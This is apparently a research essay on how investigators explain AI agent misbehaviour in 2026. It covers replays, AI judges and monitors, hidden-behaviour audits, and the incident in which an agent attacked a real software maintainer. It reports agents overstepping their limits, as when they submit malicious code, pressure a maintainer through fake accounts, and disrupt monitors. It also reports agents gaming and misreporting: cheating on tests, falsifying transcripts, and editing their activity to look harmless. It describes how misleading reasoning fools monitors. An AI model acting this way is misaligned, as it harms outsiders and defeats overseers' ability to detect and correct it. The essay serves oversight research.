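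The researchers could not explain why a failed attempt would lead o3 to cheat. Replaying a whole action doesn't separate the action from the reasoning behind it, so either could be responsible. o3's actions before this point were nearly identical across runs, which rules out an earlier action as the cause but not an earlier thought. A summary of o3's reasoning from just before one attempt mentioned wanting to avoid hints to maximise its score. That could be the cause, but the researchers couldn't test this because the interface didn't allow them to remove the sentence and let o3 continue.

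The method worked less well on GPT-5. Labelling its actions revealed no clear difference between runs that ended in cheating and runs that didn't. In one run, the share of hints rose gradually over ordinary steps, such as reading the rules and starting the practice game. In another, a single action seemed to explain the cheating, but GPT-5 didn't repeat it in any of 20 replays.

An unexplained action can have a large effect in one run and still explain little about the model. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs, and an unusual action that occurs in 1% of runs always leads to cheating. Replaying the runs that contain the action would show that it was decisive in each of them, but at least 19 of every 20 cases of cheating would have some other explanation.

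Gerson and Aditya also replayed GPT-5's run 200 times from just after it had lost the practice game, and it cheated in 43 of the replays. They published ten summaries of its reasoning in which it expressed ethical concerns about cheating before going ahead. If these summaries are accurate, GPT-5 at least sometimes recognised what it was doing, which counts against an innocent mistake. But outsiders can't compare the summaries with the full traces, and Gerson and Aditya say they did not prove any claim about what either OpenAI model was thinking.

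### What judges miss without the reasoning

Nobody can replay every run of every agent, so companies also use AI models as judges to flag suspicious runs. Researchers can show a judge the same runs with and without the agent's reasoning to measure part of what is lost when the reasoning is withheld.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports an early comparison in which GPT-4o judged a reasoning model that was learning to make software pass its tests. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, which often openly stated its plan to cheat. OpenAI then penalised the model during training whenever the judge objected to its reasoning. The model cheated less, but the judge could detect almost none of the remaining cheating. The judge saw only the reasoning in this second experiment, so one that also saw the actions might have caught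 more.

In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), researchers gave agents a secret task alongside one the judges knew about, and tested whether the judges could catch them completing it. They set each judge to flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 completed the secret task, judges caught it 52% of the time without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time when they could see it. Seeing the reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, and judges already caught it very often without them. The set of tasks was small, and METR describes the work as preliminary.

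Withholding the reasoning can also make almost no difference. In *A False Average* (2026), a judge that saw only actions flagged 37 of 38, 68 of 68 and 21 of 21 cases of cheating by three agents. The commands showed what the agents had done. By contrast, METR's strongest judge tended to fail when an agent could do most of the secret task in its reasoning, which left little to see in its actions. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that reasoning helped when it revealed a side task that the agent's actions did not. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which tested two small models, judges did much worse when they saw only actions.

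All these figures measure whether a judge detects misbehaviour, not whether it can explain it. A judge that saw only the command would detect the deletion of the monitor every time but could not explain why the agent deleted it. Some judges also detect an odd action but excuse it too easily. METR describes a case where GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a program that looks for security weaknesses, but concluded that this could be part of the agent's assigned puzzle. In effect, GPT-4o applied the plausible-explanation test and accepted the first explanation that fitted.

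A judge's catch rate can also overstate how well it detects faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. For four kinds of fault, the agent's final reply was the same as in the correct run. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. It flagged the correct runs just as often, since it had no way to tell the two apart. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on correct runs from the catch rate, which here gives zero. When the same model checked each step, it flagged every fault of these four kinds and none of 100 correct runs.

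### When the reasoning makes the judge worse

Giving a judge the reasoning can also introduce errors. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) changed the written reasoning in 800 runs by agents doing tasks on websites, but kept the actions and screenshots the same. The changes increased the rate at which judges passed failed runs by up to 90%. In one case, a judge correctly failed an agent for choosing the wrong check-in date, but passed the same run when the changed reasoning included a claim that the date was right, even though the screenshots showed otherwise.

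Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped only partly. With one kind of misleading reasoning, GPT-4o's rate of wrongly passing failed runs rose by 27 percentage points without a warning and by 18 with one. For Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, the warning reduced the rise from 7.5 points to 3. More cautious judges also tended to wrongly fail some successful runs.

The researchers in that experiment changed the text on purpose, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that biased reasoning or rationalisation can also mislead a judge unintentionally. Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of the attacks on real systems suggests that such reasoning can mislead human investigators too. Giving a judge less to read sometimes helps. *How does information access affect LLM monitors* reports that judges did better with filtered information in seven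 of eight comparisons, and with the full reasoning and actions in the other one.

### Good reasoning followed by the wrong move

A model's decision may not follow from its written reasoning, even when that reasoning is accurate. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas hold'em. Before each move, the models wrote down their estimated chance of winning the hand, the pot odds (the share of the resulting pot they would have to put in to stay in the hand), the rule for choosing a move, and their decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

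In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise if its chance of winning was above 0.30, but then wrote that 0.42 was not significantly above that threshold and called. Errors like this, where the model made reasonable estimates and identified the right rule but made the wrong decision, accounted for 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify and 8.4% of those by DeepSeek-Reasoner. DeepSeek-Reasoner's other errors came from poor estimates or close decisions.

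When Haiku departed from the rule it had just written, it was too cautious 99.5% of the time, which random arithmetic slips would not explain. The rate of these errors halved when Haiku was told to apply the rule mechanically. Wang's rule is much simpler than good poker strategy, and an expert might have sensible reasons not to raise with a 42% chance of winning. Haiku's caution may therefore have been better poker than the scoring suggests. But a reader who saw only its estimates and its rule would still have predicted the wrong move.

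The models' written decisions were a much better guide to their moves. Haiku departed from its stated move in only 0.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%. When Wang had software guess the decision from ordinary sentences in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26% for Haiku and a Google model, largely because the text mentioned several possible moves before settling on one. A summary that keeps one of these earlier mentions but omits the final decision could mislead an investigator in the same way.

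### Other sources of hypotheses

Replay can help investigators find a cause even if they have no theory about it. Suppose an agent took 1,000 actions before deleting its monitor. Investigators could restart it from the halfway point and see whether it is already as likely to delete the monitor as it is near the end. If so, they would look in the first half, and if not, in the second. About ten rounds would narrow the search to a single action, and they could examine what the agent had read just before it. With 20 replays per round, this would take 200 replays, compared with 20,000 to test every action. But the search works only if the likelihood jumps at one point, so it would have failed on the GPT-5 run in which the preference for hints grew gradually.

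An automated investigator, such as Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE, can also propose causes by comparing behaviour across many runs. It can test far more ideas than a person has time for, but it can miss a cause that none of its tests vary.

If the model's weights are available, investigators can study its activations. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise a particular pattern in those activations. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) used one to predict whether gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, was about to reveal a secret. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random case in which the model revealed the secret above a random case in which it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.93, while two AI judges that read the same reasoning as text, with the secret hidden, scored 0.60 and 0.36.

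The comparison favours the probe, because researchers had trained it, but not the judges, on labelled examples of this behaviour. Still, the result shows that a model's activations can contain information that a judge doesn't get from the model's words. But a probe detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so it has the limitation that Shah described. It could show that an agent was about to delete a monitor, but not why.

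### Checking whether investigators find the right answer

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 test cases in which the answer is known, unlike in a real incident. They trained versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback or presenting fake solutions to impossible coding problems, and then trained them not to admit to these behaviours.

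The investigator was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it different tools and repeated each investigation 16 times. These were some of the results:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
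| Chat and a tool that changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat and a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

The last tool used a second AI model to write the pieces of text. When the investigator had to write them itself, it succeeded about as often as with ordinary chat, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool.

Tools that read or change activations helped with some models. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had received the weaker training against confessing. If those models had received the stronger training, the tools lowered the average success rate by about 3.5 points. Among models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved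 on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Investigators sometimes had the right evidence and still missed the answer. For a model that faked coding solutions, one tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Transcript summaries directly described another model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but investigators misread it as flattery. Investigators who read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of those who read them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one, which supports Shah's argument.

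Real investigations may succeed less often than these rates suggest. An investigator with ten guesses still has to work out which is right, and behaviours that researchers add through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own. Investigators in the study also had to identify a general habit, whereas investigators of an incident have to explain a particular action. And because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the results don't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Including models with no implanted behaviour, and allowing "nothing found" as an answer, would measure that.

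## What did investigators of the 2026 incidents conclude, and on what evidence?

Investigators of real incidents have no known answer to check their conclusions against, as there was for the hidden behaviours in AuditBench. When AI agents attacked several real organisations in 2026, some investigators read the agents' full reasoning and reran the models, while others had only the logs of the systems the agents had reached. The case with the most evidence is an attack by Claude Mythos 5 on a real software project, because two organisations had the complete transcript and could rerun the model.

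### The attack on a software project

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, was running a hacking exercise in which each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to see the most the agents could do. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried the intended methods and failed. It then found that one of the simulated machines regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and wrongly concluded that a project there was part of the exercise.

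The project's owners had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. A faulty prompt had sometimes led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go outside the exercise to solve the task, and nobody had told it not to deceive people online. But AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

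At that stage AISI couldn't say when the agent had understood that it was acting on the real world. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes a passage of written reasoning in which the agent ruled out one method of attack because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table". The agent then went back and forth over whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that it was on the real GitHub, "so the consequences are genuine", while it continued the attack. This reasoning could be used to argue either that the agent was confused or that it didn't care.

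Part of the agent's reasoning was also missing. In one place, the AI model that summarized it returned a refusal instead of a summary, apparently because the summary would have had to describe deception. Investigators who have only summaries may therefore miss the most important passages. AISI's researchers used the full reasoning in their later investigation.

### Why one warning worked and others didn't

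On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate reports on the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) gives Anthropic's analysis. The two groups shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

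Kumari reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so at most 13% of the time. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack began, warning it that its actions could harm real people, the rate fell to 13%.

Warnings did much less once the attack was under way. According to Infobae, Mythos 5 then stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Distinguishing that rise from chance would take nearly 300 replays with the added evidence and as many without it. Anthropic calls the effect momentum. After several steps, the model treated the plan as already validated in its own progress notes, and later signs of harm no longer changed what it did.

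Järviniemi and colleagues edited the record at one of these later points, when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They had software compact the transcript into a summary, then added up to 16 edits that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the replies so that nothing reached the internet. Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run.

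Timing probably explains much of the difference between this result and the effect of Anthropic's early warning. Anthropic gave that warning before the model started attacking, whereas AISI made its edits when the model had already chosen a target and was about to act. Anthropic's late edits had almost as little effect as AISI's.

The content of the edits mattered too. AISI's 16 edits gave the model facts and left it to conclude that it should stop. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added an order not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). That is about the same rate as after Anthropic's early warning, although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%. So a late edit can work if it is an order. To separate the effects of timing and content, investigators could insert the same fact early and late, then do the same with an order.

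The three remaining attacks look like plain disobedience, but the summary could contradict itself, because the researchers had added statements to notes in which the model treated its targets as part of the exercise. One published excerpt shows Mythos 5 reasoning about the contradictions. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task would often come from the system or the user, so an order in a summary may carry less weight. Both points make the result weaker evidence that the model knowingly attacked a stranger. Still, an agent whose notes conflict about whether its target is a real person ought to stop until it knows which notes are right.

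In an earlier case, one of the misconfigured exercises that Anthropic assessed in September, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic found that making it clearer that the environment was real hardly changed the model's behavior, but that the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. It's hard to say why unambiguous evidence was enough there when direct statements were not enough in AISI's exercise. The misleading notes in the summary may explain the difference.

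### What the model said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also used the edited summaries to question Mythos 5. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked as often as before.

The same gap appeared in six of the seven models in this experiment. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't attack at all, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The size of the gap also depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, including Mythos 5.

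Mythos 5 may have known it was about to hurt someone and gone ahead, or the question may have made it consider harm that it wasn't considering while it worked. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to judge harm well when asked, but not to apply that judgement during a long and difficult task. They couldn't test this because they didn't know enough about how Anthropic trained it.

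In the secret-number experiment, Kimi K2 Thinking defended its cheating afterward. Self-justification can't explain Mythos 5's answers, because they went against its own plan, but they may still have depended on who would see them. In the package case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. An analysis of its activations also gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. Either finding is a reason to be cautious about any single answer, whichever side it supports.

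### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. By this they mean reasoning that leads the model to conclude wrongly that its approach to the task is safe and acceptable, when a proper look at the evidence would not support that. Anthropic had used the same term on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and in its September assessment of the earlier incidents it called much the same fault biased reasoning.

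For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted as a target because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Suppose the model initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the maintainer is an AI agent, and that 30% of projects contain such a file whether the maintainer is an AI agent or a human. Finding the file should then leave its estimate at 50%.

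The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. Every model used some. Mythos 5 used the most, although some of the other Anthropic models were less capable, so lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on. If the reasoning had only been careless, some of the errors should have supported the opposite conclusion.

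A less damning explanation is that a model in a hacking exercise has good reason to expect most of what it meets to be simulated. If it starts out 95% sure of this, it will be wrong about a real maintainer even without any bias towards finishing its task, and it may add bad reasons when asked to explain itself. The count could also be lopsided, because people who know that the maintainer was real may be slower to notice a bad argument that the maintainer was real.

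However, a strong expectation doesn't explain why the model's view changed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more and more often as the task went on, though it had found no evidence for this. Infobae reports that it also described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while calling other users in the same conversation real. A general belief that everything was simulated would have covered those users too. The model had seen a machine in the exercise contacting GitHub, which gave it a reason, though a poor one, to single out this project.

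In a related test on the package case, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the original model had received during the attack, without what came before. The copies were much more likely than the original model to read these results as signs of a real system. This is consistent with motivated reasoning by the original model, since the copies had no attack to continue. But the original model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the copies presumably lacked that information because they saw each result on its own. The test would be more informative if the copies received the original instructions but had no task to finish.

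Investigators could also separate bias from expectation with an exercise that reverses what the model needs to believe, allowing it to proceed only if its target is real. If Mythos 5 then made bad arguments that simulated targets were real, an expectation of simulation couldn't explain them.

Even if the reasoning was biased, it may not have caused the attack. In AISI's experiment, the model attacked just as often in situations where it would have said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person. In the package case, when the model saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes wrote that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were simulated. Late in the task, then, the claim that the people were simulated looks more like a rationalisation than a reason. But Anthropic's early warning greatly reduced the attacks, so the prospect of harm must have affected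 the model's decisions before it attacked. Perhaps the model considered harm when it chose a plan and then largely stopped reconsidering.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias was most likely towards completing the task, though they call this difficult to analyse. Infobae reports that Anthropic took the same view, saying the model had no goals of its own and was trying to solve the exercise throughout. The source of the bias is unclear. Anthropic looked through its models' training and found examples of biased reasoning, but no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and adding more training exercises aimed at alignment reduced it.

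### Was Mythos 5 unusual?

One model repeated the attack in 83% of replays. To check whether this depended on the details of one exercise, Järviniemi and colleagues had an AI system generate 100 different simulated hacking challenges. In each, the model started with notes about its failed attempts and could try to attack somebody outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its trace when it held back |
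|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, so a judge who saw only their actions would rate them equally safe, but their traces suggest that they are not. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked impractical, it might go ahead when one was easy. One could check this by removing the obstacles and running GPT-5.5 again.

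The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are encouraging, but these models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked, it recognised the purpose of the test in 45% of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models behave better or recognise tests better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It was right, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. AISI still advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, since some models also claim to be in a simulation when they aren't.

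The rates also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the package case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. AISI's figures are 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The two tests measured somewhat different actions, and Mythos 5 did worst on both, but neither gives a rate to expect elsewhere.

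### The Mythos 5 case without its trace

If the investigators had had only the commands that Mythos 5 ran, they could still have counted how often it attacked in replays, and most of the results above would be the same. But they would have had more trouble deciding what to change. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected a mistaken belief about simulation because the model had called the people it was attacking "personas". Without that word, they would have seen an agent that invented several people to deceive a stranger and, after someone challenged its code in public, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. They would probably have concluded that it was knowingly attacking real people, and might have stopped investigating.

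Relying on the trace without the experiments leads to the opposite mistake, as in the account of the package case that Anthropic later withdrew. AISI's researchers acknowledge that they too rely heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, which they have no clear way to verify. But they say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the reasoning.

Automated monitors can make the same mistake as people. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the package attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Anthropic also says its internal systems would have flagged the attack on the software project immediately, according to The Indian Express. A company can therefore stop an attack like this without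 knowing why the agent attempted it, as long as the agent's explanation doesn't mislead the monitor.

### METR and the attack on Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues had access to the agents' reasoning behind the attack on Hugging Face, but on terms set by OpenAI. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's scorer worked. That conclusion relies largely on the agents' own words, as Anthropic's withdrawn account did.

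The investigators' conclusion has some advantages over that account. They don't work for the company that built the agents, and many agents gave similar reasons. The agents' actions also fit the conclusion, since some agents falsified parts of their transcripts to fool a scorer. But copies of the same model may share the same bias, so their reports aren't independent evidence.

There are also too many transcripts for people to read them all closely, so they have to use AI models to help. METR's chief scientist called its AI analysts "very credulous". A credulous analyst may do little harm when listing the commands an agent ran, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the agent meant what it wrote.

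Anthropic faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case because it did not cover the transcripts containing it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. This search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but if an agent's reasoning can persuade a monitor that an attack is harmless, it might persuade Claude too.

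Investigators could check the conclusion about Hugging Face by restarting the agents in a simulated copy of their test and giving them a complete description of the scorer. Agents whose only goal was to understand the scorer would then have little reason to break in anywhere. If they attacked as often as before, they probably had another goal, such as getting the answers. This check would require running the models, and METR has since asked for outside investigators to be able to do so.

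METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader in some respects. It covers the four earlier incidents, gives METR transcripts from outside the period of those incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. AISI is also giving METR its transcripts of the attack on the software project. These reviews could show whether outsiders reach the same view of Mythos 5 as Anthropic.

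Without the reasoning, the best account of the attack would be the one Hugging Face pieced together from its logs, and an ordinary reader of those logs would have suspected theft. Hugging Face had little reason to think of the scorer, which was part of a test at another company.

### What logs can support

Three parties in the AISI case judged the agent's actions without needing to know its reasons. The maintainer saw only some submitted code and a number of messages, which were enough to reject the code. A member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken the site's terms of service.

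They would have found it harder to work out who was responsible. The fake accounts looked like separate people, and most readers would assume a criminal had written malicious code. The one good public clue was a set of messages in which an agent offered to work with other agents on the same challenge. But these messages were also an agent's statements, and a human attacker could have written them as a disguise.

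AISI's first sign of trouble was also a log entry, which showed unusual data leaving one of its systems. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the code the agent had submitted. They could do this because AISI was running the agent and had its transcript. Someone at the receiving end would have known only where the traffic seemed to come from.

Outside reports on OpenAI agents on United Nations and US government websites also had to rely on logs. A website's log can show which pages a visitor requested, in what order and from which IP address. If the address belongs to a known company, that is fair evidence of whose computers sent the requests, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent was in control. Hundreds of requests a minute would suggest a program, but it could be ordinary software rather than an agent.

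Investigators can infer some purposes from logs. A visitor who tries one password after another is trying to get in, and one who downloads every public report on a subject probably wants the reports. But logs can't show what the visitor hoped to do next, or whether an agent thought a government website was part of an exercise. The Mythos 5 case raised the same questions, and investigators needed the trace and many replays to make progress on them.

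### Agents that disrupted monitoring

In October OpenAI reported that it could not convincingly explain why some of its agents had disrupted monitoring. This resembles the case of the deleted monitor, and the same innocent and alarming explanations are possible.

A developer can usually read its own agents' reasoning and run them again, so lack of access is probably not the whole problem. The agents may have written nothing relevant, or given reasons that didn't match what they did. Someone who could see only their actions would probably have chosen the most alarming explanation, because an agent that wanted to escape monitoring would disrupt the monitor. OpenAI could have chosen the most reassuring explanation, and outsiders would have found it hard to dispute. Anthropic gave a reassuring explanation in July and didn't withdraw it until September.

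## How much evidence should it take to clear or blame an agent?

OpenAI can't explain why some of its agents disrupted monitoring, but it still has to decide how to treat them. If it changes nothing until it knows the cause, it is in practice treating them as innocent. The decision should depend on how likely misalignment is and how much harm would result from wrongly clearing or wrongly blaming them.

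### From suspicion to probability

Suppose an investigator reviews 1,000 suspicious acts, of which 50 (5%) result from misalignment and the other 950 are mistakes. A test gives an incriminating result for 80% of the misaligned acts and 8% of the mistakes, so this result is ten times as likely under misalignment. Incriminating results come from 40 misaligned acts and 76 mistakes. An act with an incriminating result therefore has a 40 in 116 chance of being misaligned, or about 34%.

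A second, independent test of the same strength would incriminate 32 of those 40 misaligned acts and about 6 of the 76 mistakes, which raises the probability to about 84%. Working with odds is quicker. The odds of misalignment start at 1 to 19, and each incriminating result multiplies them by ten, giving 10 to 19 after the first test and 100 to 19 after the second. A clean result on the first test would have lowered the probability from 5% to about 1.1%.

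The second result adds much less evidence if both tests can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose half of the 76 innocent agents that failed the first test did so because they took the situation for a puzzle in which breaking the rules was allowed. Those 38 agents would fail any other test that put them in a similar situation. With a couple more failing by chance, about 40 innocent agents would fail both tests, along with 32 misaligned ones. The probability that an agent that failed both tests is misaligned is then about 45%. An investigator who multiplied the odds by ten for each test would wrongly report 84%.

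*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls for lines of evidence that don't share confounds. This is harder than running several experiments, because two sets of replays in the same simulator share the simulator's flaws, and an agent's trace and its later answers may share a bias.

### What each error costs

Let F be the harm done by taking some measure against an innocent agent, and M the harm done by failing to take it against a misaligned one. If p is the probability of misalignment, the measure is worth taking when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is above:

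F / (F + M)

The threshold differs for each measure, as these invented figures show:

| Measure | F | M | Take it if misalignment is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a person check the agent's riskier commands | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Withdraw the agent from sensitive work | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Announce that the model is misaligned | 300 | 100 | 75% |

With a 5% prior, the company should start checking commands before it runs any test, because even a clean result would leave the probability at 1.1%, just above the threshold for checking. One incriminating result is barely enough to justify withdrawing the agent from sensitive work. Two would justify the announcement if they came from independent tests, but not if they came from the two overlapping ones.

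A company therefore doesn't need a single verdict of guilty or innocent. Some people doubt that developers would ever withdraw a misaligned model, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly replies that they have many options short of withdrawal, such as monitoring that makes the model safer but less useful, or more staff and computing power for the safety team. It also argues that even a company racing its competitors has a reason to act, because a model that sabotages research slows the company down.

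That argument works best when the company itself would suffer the harm. In the attack on the software project, the person at risk was an outsider. If the company bore only 10 of the 100 points of harm in the second row and ignored the rest, it would keep the agent in sensitive work until misalignment was 83% likely.

### Ten innocent explanations

The 5% prior was an assumption, and the verdict is sensitive to it. After the same two independent tests, someone who started at 1% should be at 50%, and someone who started at 20% should be at 96%. Investigators can avoid some disputes over the prior by reporting how much more likely their results are if the agent is misaligned than if it isn't, which readers can then apply to their own priors.

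The ten alarming behaviours with milder explanations in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* are weak evidence for a low prior on misalignment. Ten cases would be a small sample even if they had been drawn at random. If 26% of alarming acts were really misalignment, ten random ones would still all be innocent about 5% of the time.

The essay's cases were also chosen to make a point, and some of the investigators had a stake in the findings. Anthropic explained the behaviour of its own models in three cases, and the group behind the essay or its close collaborators investigated four others. The explanations may still be right, but a developer has an obvious interest in finding that its model was confused.

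The label "benign" is also too broad. One entry describes a model so eager to finish its tasks that it used methods its users wouldn't have endorsed. If the model knew they would object, it was misaligned by the essay's definition, even without a hidden goal. The list is better evidence that dramatic explanations such as self-preservation are often wrong than that agents rarely do things they know they shouldn't.

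The attacks by Claude models on real organisations are an obvious contrast to the ten benign cases. Anthropic says its audit before release found no sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Most of the ten benign cases came from tests of some kind, so they may be weak evidence about behaviour that tests fail to provoke.

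A larger collection wouldn't solve the problem by itself. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this figure describes their collection and not the risk of using agents. It also isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an incident does harm, because it depends on which kinds of events are included. Harm is concentrated in events outside the laboratory and in safety failures, while security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations mostly show only what could happen. Adding more demonstrations would therefore lower the percentage without making any agent safer. A second person checked every record, which improves accuracy but can't make the collection representative.

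A developer can get a better prior from its own monitoring, because the prior should be the share of misaligned actions among those that reach an investigator. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, ten of them misaligned, and its monitor flags nine of the ten. If the monitor also flags 0.1% of ordinary actions, there are about 1,000 false alarms alongside the nine real cases, so the prior is about 0.9%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% raises the prior to about 8%. It also reduces the labour needed, since investigators would have about 110 cases a day instead of about 1,000. The developer would have to estimate the number of misaligned actions from past investigations, so early mistakes in judging cases would distort later priors.

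### False alarms and good excuses

People who want a high standard of proof worry about credibility. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that sensational reports about AI behaviour make later, genuine cases harder to believe. Suppose investigators announce misalignment in 80% of real cases and 8% of innocent ones. An announcement should raise a listener's estimate of the probability of misalignment from 5% to 34%. If the listener has come to think that investigators would announce misalignment in 40% of innocent cases, the same announcement should raise the estimate only to about 10%.

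The same essay gives a reason to worry about setting the standard too high. A capable misaligned agent would probably act when it has plausible deniability, so the worst cases may look the most innocent. Suppose the initial probability of misalignment is 5%, and innocent agents have a good excuse for 90% of their suspicious acts. If a clumsy saboteur has one for only 20%, finding a good excuse lowers the probability to 1.2%. But a careful saboteur might have one for 95%, in which case the probability stays slightly over 5%. Investigators should therefore give less weight to excuses as agents become more capable.

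Both worries are reasonable, and a developer can respond to both by keeping its public claims cautious and its internal precautions strict. It should also carry evidence over from one incident to the next. If each incident is only 1.5 times as likely with a misaligned model as with an aligned one, a single incident raises the probability of misalignment from 5% to about 7%, and an investigator would sensibly close the case. Ten independent incidents raise it to 75%, but a company that returned to 5% after each one would close all ten cases.

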